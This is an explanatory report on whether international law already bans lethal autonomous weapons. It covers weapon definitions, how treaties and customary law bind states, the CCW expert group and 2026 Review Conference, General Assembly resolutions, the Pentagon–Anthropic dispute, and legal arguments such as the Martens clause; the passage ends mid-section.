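# Are lethal autonomous weapons already banned by international law?

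## What people believe, and what a ban in international law would require

No treaty bans lethal autonomous weapons as a class. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, while campaigners and newspapers call them killer robots. International humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs how wars are fought, applies to them as it does to any other weapon, so a commander who deliberately sends one against civilians commits a war crime. But these general rules about attacks don't ban the weapons themselves. States have discussed a ban since 2014, chiefly among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Those talks have produced only texts that are not legally binding.

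### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definitions depend much more on what the human operator does than on how sophisticated the machine is. The best-known set comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

With a "human in the loop", a person selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon carries out the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the example of certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has selected.

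With a "human on the loop", the weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. The Phalanx gun on many warships, for example, has an automatic mode in which it detects an incoming missile and opens fire within seconds, but a sailor can stop it.

When the human is "out of the loop", nobody needs to do anything after activating the weapon. One example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from around 1990, which circles until it finds an enemy radar and then dives onto it. Tan (2026) gives a newer example, Russia's V2U, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

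The line between autonomous weapons and other weapons is not always clear. A Phalanx in automatic mode selects and attacks targets without further human action; a sailor can intervene but does not have to. A ban on everything that fits the basic definition would therefore cover ship defences that navies have relied on for decades. A land mine also goes off without further human action, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines, cyber weapons and unguided munitions.

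No definition of lethal autonomous weapons is internationally binding. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that international forums had not agreed on one. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, quotes a December 2025 draft from the CCW talks, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The parties agreed on a text in September 2026, but it isn't legally binding either.

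Small differences in wording would matter a good deal in a treaty. The American definition requires only that a weapon "select and engage" targets. If a treaty's definition also required the weapon to *identify* its target, a government could argue that its own system falls outside the rule because a human identified the target beforehand. Loose definitions probably also explain why the Congressional Research Service can describe these systems as "not yet in widespread development" while the press reports that countries already use them.

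### How a rule comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent comes in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but obliges nobody to follow it. Governments then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing commits a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state gives its formal consent by ratifying, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession. The treaty binds the states that have consented once it enters into force, which happens when it meets a condition set in its text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications.

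A rule of customary international law binds states even if they have signed no treaty, with a possible exception for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Such a rule forms when states generally follow a practice and do so because they accept it as law, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For autonomous weapons, those would presumably include the states that build them, so a customary ban could hardly form while they continue to do so.

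Most of what the United Nations produces on disarmament is neither a treaty nor customary international law. A General Assembly resolution on weapons is a recommendation. Declarations and sets of principles are political commitments, which a government can break without breaking the law. In November 2023, the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. By the Congressional Research Service's count, 58 states had endorsed it a year later, but their endorsement created no legal duty.

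Resolutions can still serve as evidence that a customary rule exists. The International Court of Justice considered this argument in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, whose use the General Assembly had repeatedly declared illegal. The court accepted that such resolutions may sometimes carry weight, but found that these did not prove a legal prohibition, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Anyone who argues that General Assembly votes establish a ban on autonomous weapons has to address that finding.

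### A real ban: blinding lasers

Blinding laser weapons are an example of a weapon that states did outlaw under the CCW, whose parties adopted Protocol IV in October 1995. Under its first article, it is "prohibited to employ" laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary corrective lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The same article forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone. A later article defines permanent blindness using a specific score on an eye chart.

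The ban is narrow. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or attack optical equipment. The protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate use, though parties must take all feasible precautions against it. It also does not forbid developing or stockpiling the weapons.

Protocol IV, the CCW's laser ban, entered into force on 30 July 1998, nearly three years after its adoption, because a CCW protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states have notified their consent to it. States consent to each protocol separately, so a state can belong to the CCW without being bound by the laser ban. More than 100 states have accepted the ban, though the United States did so only in 2009. For states that have not, any prohibition has to come from customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that such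 a prohibition exists.

No equivalent treaty exists for autonomous weapons. There is no operative provision prohibiting them, no definition of what a ban covers, no date of entry into force and no list of parties.

### Three claims in one word

The claim that lethal autonomous weapons are already banned is false if "banned" means that international law prohibits the whole class, but true if it means that some designs or uses are unlawful. For instance, a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target violates humanitarian law whether or not a human fires it. "Banned" can also be a loose way of saying that many states want a ban. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban, which suggests that they think the whole class isn't banned yet.

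### Where the belief comes from

Some of the confusion concerns American policy. The Congressional Research Service briefing notes that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit the development or use of these weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the directive's 2023 revision, pointed out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". When the revision came out, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks lists the supposed prohibition as myth number one.

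The mistake is understandable because the directive's requirement sounds restrictive. Designers must build every system so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve each shot, though many readers will take it that way. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment by considering the conditions the weapon will meet and deciding to send it, after which it may act on its own.

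The rest of the directive is mostly procedure, which sets serious requirements but permits weapons that meet them. Testers must establish that a system works as expected against an adversary who adapts to it, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. If the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Systems that fall under the senior review need approval from three top officials before formal development and from three before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of "urgent military need".

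Sources in 2026 disagreed about whether the directive had changed since 2023. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. Later accounts don't support this. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force in April. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) did the same in the summer, but noted that the requirement had never been clearly defined.

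President Trump ordered a rewrite of the policy, however, in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, and the Pentagon had 90 days to complete it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a senator's concern about that speed. The 2023 wording is therefore safe to cite up to the summer of 2026 but needs checking after early September. In June, a Senate committee also approved a bill that would write the review process into statute and specify what human judgment involves, including a means for operators to intervene or shut a system down. The committee limited its flat prohibition to the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

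The directive is also only national policy. Even if it banned autonomous weapons, it would bind only the US military, and a later administration could withdraw it.

Headlines about diplomacy can mislead readers in a different way. In September 2026 The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran a story titled *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Someone who read only the headline might well think the United Nations had just made a law, but the story described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. News of a lopsided General Assembly vote can be misread in the same way.

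A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic then made the legal question matter in practice. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court denied the company's motion for a stay, which undid the injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump's June memorandum went further and required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government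 use (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*).

The argument would have had little point if international law already banned the weapons. "All lawful purposes", the other wording reported in the dispute, would then have excluded them, and Anthropic would have had much less need for its own clause. The company did not base its refusal on illegality. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted guardrails that fit military uses "so long as they're lawful", in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026). That condition is not a promise not to build killer robots, though it sounds like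 one to anyone who assumes they are illegal. Dorsey and colleagues also object that it leaves open who interprets the law.

Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether people think lethal autonomous weapons are already illegal. In March 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 US adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants limits on military AI. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% agreed that decisions about using lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment and that AI systems should not make them alone, with a margin of error of two points. People would agree with that whether they thought the weapons were already illegal or thought they were legal but dreadful. Directive 3000.09 is quite possibly consistent with it too.

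*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, which is also a finding about what people want.

No published survey seems to have asked people whether autonomous weapons are already illegal, so the extent of the misconception is unmeasured. The evidence that it exists is indirect. Analysts keep correcting mistakes on the subject, but these are mostly about Pentagon policy rather than international law.

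## What the United Nations talks and votes have produced

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced meeting reports, a list of principles, several mandates for further talks, and a set of "elements" for an instrument that may become a treaty. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject every year from 2023 to 2025. None of these texts requires a state to give up an autonomous weapon.

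### From informal meetings to guiding principles

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties. Their task was only "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised, and their reports have no legal force.

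The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 at their Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting held about every five years. The Group first met in 2017. Despite its name, any CCW party can send a delegation, and most of the speakers are diplomats who present their government's position. The Group can recommend measures to the parties but cannot make law.

The talks' best-known product is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in November 2019. The first affirms that international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones. Under the second, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The third is that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages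 of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. Other principles cover a responsible chain of human command, the legal review of new weapons, the risk that terrorists might acquire them, and the need to avoid anthropomorphising the machines.

The principles are political commitments, and none of them prohibits a weapon. Where they use the word "must", they mostly repeat duties that states already had. The third principle does not rule out a weapon that a person programs, launches and then leaves alone, provided that the result is lawful. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, cited the principles in a 2023 debate to argue that the Group was the "only and best forum" for the subject, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

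### How one state can block a decision

The CCW parties and the Group decide by consensus, without a vote. The chair puts forward a text and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the text passes, even if several delegations dislike it. A single delegation that objects and will not give way can block the text, however many others support it. In practice the chair usually looks for wording that the objector can tolerate, so a determined minority often weakens a text rather than blocking it.

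The Group sometimes fails to agree on any text. It was supposed to give the Sixth Review Conference a report in December 2021 but could not agree on one, so the chairperson issued a summary instead, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. The conference then told the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the mandate reproduced by the GGE on LAWS (2022). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had wanted treaty negotiations and called this "shockingly short of the outcome the world needs".

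States can also object over matters unrelated to weapons. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting unless they restricted the participation of observers, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Russia isn't the only state that has used the consensus rule to its advantage. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a campaigners' account of one session, blames both Russia and the United States for objecting to references to human control.

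Governments are already free to stay out of a treaty, but the rule also lets them block it for everyone else, at least inside the CCW. They don't always do so. The United States, for example, let the laser protocol through 14 years before joining it.

### The 2023 mandate

In November 2023 the parties asked the Group to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Elements" are building blocks for a text, and "instrument" can mean a treaty or a political declaration, so governments could accept this wording whether or not they wanted a treaty.

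The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, noted in Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that this was the Group's first three-year mandate. Its report was due at the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, though the parties hoped for it a year earlier. The chair worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented on it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version, opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any paragraph could still be removed, and some were.

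Support for starting negotiations grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

### The report of 4 September 2026

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, in what the Group calls a "characterization", as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" so that loss of life results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the definition and examines it phrase by phrase.

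Whether a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. Before the report's adoption, In den Bosch said on the record that the designers' purpose and the system's primary function are irrelevant, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the session. A ship's gun designed to shoot down incoming missiles would therefore presumably count if it could also fire on crewed aircraft without an operator's intervention.

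The definition leaves out cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose both the time and the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group" means one that those people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not just a category of targets. For example, the definition excludes an attack in which an officer sends a drone at a set time against a tank column that scouts have found, but it covers one in which the officer sends the same drone to look for tanks.

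Sari doubts that the wording settles as much as it seems to. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", so a weather station that only supplied data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon. The adopted text requires only that they operate together. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari replies that in a modern network of sensors and launchers, the parts that find and strike a target may differ from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the "system". Read literally, the definition could extend the duty of legal review to equipment that is not a weapon.

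The other elements concern how states should use these weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, lists the main ones:

- Weapons should operate under a responsible human chain of command and control.
- States should set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the geographical area.
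- Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon.
- States should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much.
- Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

When In den Bosch presented the report a few days later, he added that people must be able to understand a system's use and its anticipated effects. His speech is in the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which covers a preparatory meeting for that conference.

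None of this amounts to a rule that a person must approve each attack. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated that the report's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct human control. It took the word "must" in the text to reflect duties that each state already had. It said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. This was one government's reading, but it would be hard to argue that the elements bind Türkiye after this statement, and other governments can point to the report's caveat that it does not prejudge the nature of any instrument.

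Supporters of a treaty mostly favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. The September report contains only an outline of this approach. In den Bosch described its legal part as affirming that humanitarian law applies, together with "related prohibitions, regulations, and specifications". According to 日本時事新聞, however, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that the Group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict, and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but is not in the final text. The text also omits a prohibition that the ICRC (2026) had recommended before the last session, on systems "designed or used to target humans directly".

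Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also regrets that the report does not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The complaints are fair, but the text is probably the most detailed description of these weapons that Russia, China and the United States have all accepted. It has no legal force. The Group asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and the conference endorsed them.

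### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. It was due to close on the 20th but ran into the early hours of the 21st.

In a working paper of 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Group negotiate a new treaty, a CCW protocol, over 25 days of meetings in 2027 and submit a draft that year. They argued that delegations could settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of repeating the discussion. Another proposal, in a conference document, also called for a protocol but allowed until 2028.

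In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding text instead. A first version would be ready by the end of 2029, and the Group would report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. That would have been enough to approve negotiations under majority rule. The United States was among those opposed. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves the form of human control. Three weeks before the conference, Israel, the United States and Russia had all voted against a General Assembly draft that called for negotiations.

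The parties "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" and gave themselves two years for the work, Thöni told the news agency AFP in a story published by The New Indian Express (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Thöni said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate".

The mandate is in the conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. According to 日本時事新聞, the Group must write an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument must state which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The Group must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing further. It must report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties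 should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The Group will meet for ten days a year. In 2027 its sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will report on progress at the parties' meeting of 10 to 12 November.

Reactions to the mandate differed. The Swiss foreign ministry, in the press release that Ziegler reproduces, welcomed "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Group's 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate", but the object of the work has changed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. Thöni expects the work to distinguish weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states can regulate, so the two-tier approach may come back.

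A binding protocol is still years away. The Group would have to recommend one in 2028 and the parties would have to adopt it, both by consensus. If the parties did so in November 2028 and states then accepted it as quickly as they did the laser protocol, it would take effect in the second half of 2031. Even that may be optimistic, because the November conference could not agree on its agenda or rules of procedure.

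### The General Assembly's votes

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can stop a resolution there. Each autumn since 2023, a draft on autonomous weapons has gone first to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. All UN members sit on it, but its vote only sends the draft to the full Assembly, which votes again. The totals of the two votes differ slightly because some delegations are absent or change their position.

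| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 (1 November) | Resolution 78/241: 152, 4, 11 (22 December) | That the Secretary-General gather states' views and report on them |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 (5 November) | Resolution 79/62: 166, 3, 15 (2 December) | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
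| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 (6 November) | Resolution 80/57: adopted 1 December | That CCW parties work towards completing the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 (29 October) | No vote confirmed by 5 December | That CCW parties move on to negotiating an instrument |

The figure of 163 in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* comes from a committee vote. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the first two resolutions but opposed the third.

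The General Assembly's requests have been modest. In 2024 it asked for consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots calls it "extremely disappointing" that the next resolution neither ordered more consultations nor reflected what the campaign sees as the majority's wish to start treaty negotiations urgently.

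These resolutions would not become law even if every state voted for them. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly may discuss disarmament and make recommendations to member states. It can bind them on the organisation's internal business, such as the budget, but not on the weapons they own. The wording of its resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), reflects this. The Assembly "underlines", "stresses" and "calls upon", and it "decides" only once, to put the subject on the following year's agenda. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether such votes can help to prove a customary rule.

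The states in these majorities have not voted for a ban either. In resolution 80/57 they reaffirmed the existing rule that nobody may use a weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They also noted but did not endorse the Secretary-General's call for a legally binding instrument on the two-tier model.

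## The case that existing law already forbids autonomous weapons

Some lawyers think lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are already illegal. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, makes the case most directly in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*. She supports a ban treaty but does not think the law needs one, because existing principles are "fully sufficient to make the use of LAWS unlawful". On this view, the main use of a treaty would be to teach engineers and arms buyers about rules that already bind them. Campaigners also cite the Martens clause, an old treaty provision on humanity and public conscience. One could also argue that worldwide concern about these weapons has become customary law.

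### The rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a matching numbered rule for nearly all of them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies the rules one at a time to autonomous weapons.

| Rule | Protocol I | Customary rule | What it requires |
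|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature | Article 51(4)(b) and (c) | 71 | Nobody may use a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. |
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | 1 and 7 | Attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and direct attacks only at military targets. |
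| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 | Nobody may launch an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to its concrete and direct military advantage. |
| Precautions in attack | Article 57 | 15 to 21 | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, minimise civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. |
| Weapons review | Article 36 | None | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". |

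Only the first of these rules prohibits a weapon in itself. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can use it lawfully in the circumstances it is intended for. A commander can still use a weapon that passes this test in an indiscriminate *attack*, for instance by sending it somewhere it cannot operate reliably.

Most states, including Russia and China, are parties to the Protocol. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not, but customary law still binds them. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that all states must observe the fundamental rules of humanitarian law, "whether or not they have ratified the conventions that contain them". One of these rules, the court said, is that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets.

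It is less certain whether customary law requires weapons review. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats Article 36 as restating a customary duty, but the Red Cross study lists no such rule. The U.S. Department of Defense reviews its weapons for legality as a matter of policy.

### Whether a person must choose each target

The most serious argument for illegality is that these rules require judgements only a person can make. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could not weigh proportionality or read subtle human behaviour. It makes this argument first about policing, then extends it to war.

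The legal judgements are hard. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to sell them, the law protects the thief from attack. If the thief wants to help the enemy, soldiers may attack for as long as the thief is taking part in the hostilities. A sensor would register the same behaviour in both cases. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also look much like one about to shoulder it. Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit and can both change within the hour.

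A weapon that attacks without a person making these judgements at that moment is not necessarily unlawful. The rules bind people, and Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". No legal text expressly requires a person to choose each target, so a person can make the judgement earlier, when deciding to activate the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, by the military lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013), opens with a similar point from Seneca, that a sword is only "a tool in the killer's hands". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the same point in legal terms, arguing that distinction governs attacks, which are acts, and that a machine that "executes processes" does not act.

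The ICRC, which wants new law, also accepts that a human always makes the decision to launch. It concludes that the commander must ensure, at activation, that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. A commander could meet that standard with a radar-hunting munition that flies for an hour over a stretch of front where the only radars are military, but would find it very hard to meet over a city.

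The best textual support for a continuing human role is the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful (Article 57(2)(b), Rule 19). Someone who has lost contact with a weapon cannot cancel its attack. But nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and shells are lawful. The comparison is imperfect because a shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for hours as civilians come and go. The ICRC suggests a sensible middle position, which is that the rules on precautions may require a commander to use a different weapon if it is feasible to do so and the other weapon would reduce civilian harm by allowing a person to intervene. This would make many uses of autonomous weapons unlawful, depending on what other weapons the commander has.

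O'Connell's version of the argument relies on a narrow idea of the weapon as a system that learns, whose algorithms can override the limits programmers set and whose choices nobody can foresee. Existing law probably does forbid such systems. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works after activation in ways its user cannot foresee, and compares using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes a more permissive view, under which a system need only be predictable enough for its mission. Under either standard, the argument does not apply to the Phalanx or the Harpy, because neither rewrites its own targeting rules during operation.

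O'Connell also argues that even a predictable weapon would be unlawful, because commanders must oversee battlefield operations. O'Connell defines this duty using four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey: awareness of the context of each attack, the ability to notice unexpected changes, the power to abort, and time to deliberate. O'Connell acknowledges that this "amounts to a ban on autonomous systems". But Sharkey's conditions are a proposal. The customary rule O'Connell cites makes commanders criminally responsible if they knew, or had reason to know, of their subordinates' war crimes and failed to act, but it does not require them to supervise each shot.

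O'Connell also worries that a machine might start a war, in breach of the UN Charter's prohibition on force. The Charter forbids aggression with any weapon, including an autonomous one, but it "neither expressly prohibits, nor permits, the use of any specific weapon", according to the UN's summary of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

The case that existing law forbids autonomous weapons is much stronger when the weapons target people. Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender or are left defenceless by wounds, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender might breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors (Article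 40, Rule 46).

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise raised hands. It adds that an attack's legality depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker, so a pilot strafing a trench need not know who in it is already wounded. That defence is weaker for a commander who could have sent a remotely piloted drone with a better view, because Article 57 also governs the choice of weapon. Even so, a significant risk of violations does not make every use of an autonomous weapon unlawful.

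The dispute over how much human involvement the law requires is long-standing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) described both states and independent experts as divided on it. This disagreement makes it difficult to claim that the law already clearly requires a human decision on each target.

### The Martens clause

Human Rights Watch made a different argument in 2018, based on the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Under the Protocol's version, Article 1(2), established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers.

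Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. It says that using these weapons to kill violates the principles of humanity, because a machine cannot feel compassion or appreciate the value of the life it ends. As evidence that they violate the dictates of public conscience, it cites opinion polls, open letters from experts, and the 26 states that supported a pre-emptive ban by July 2018. It also sees an "emerging consensus" that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force.

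Whether any of this makes a weapon illegal depends on the clause's legal effect, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that experts disagree about it. Some read the clause as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties are silent. Human Rights Watch objects, with some force, that this reading makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought lawyers should use those words to resolve doubts about existing rules in favour of humanity. Under a third reading, the only one that produces a ban, humanity and public conscience are independent legal standards, and a weapon that offends either is unlawful.

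Human Rights Watch itself does not rely on that reading. Its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the clause as creating "a legal obligation to take into account ethical concerns". A government could take those concerns into account and still buy the weapon. In 2018 the organisation recommended that states comply with the clause by adopting a ban, which they would hardly need to do if the clause already imposed one.

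In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology" and said that its continuing applicability was beyond doubt. But the court used it to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, and did not derive a prohibition from it. If the clause did not outlaw nuclear weapons by itself, it is hard to see how it could outlaw a ship's anti-missile gun. Its main use has probably been to argue for new law. Human Rights Watch credits it with a role in the negotiations on blinding lasers, which ended in a treaty.

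### Whether worldwide concern has become custom

More than 150 states have voted for each General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons since 2023, and only a handful have voted against. One argument is that these votes show international law already bans the weapons. The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons is the best test of this argument. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but lawyers treat them as authoritative.

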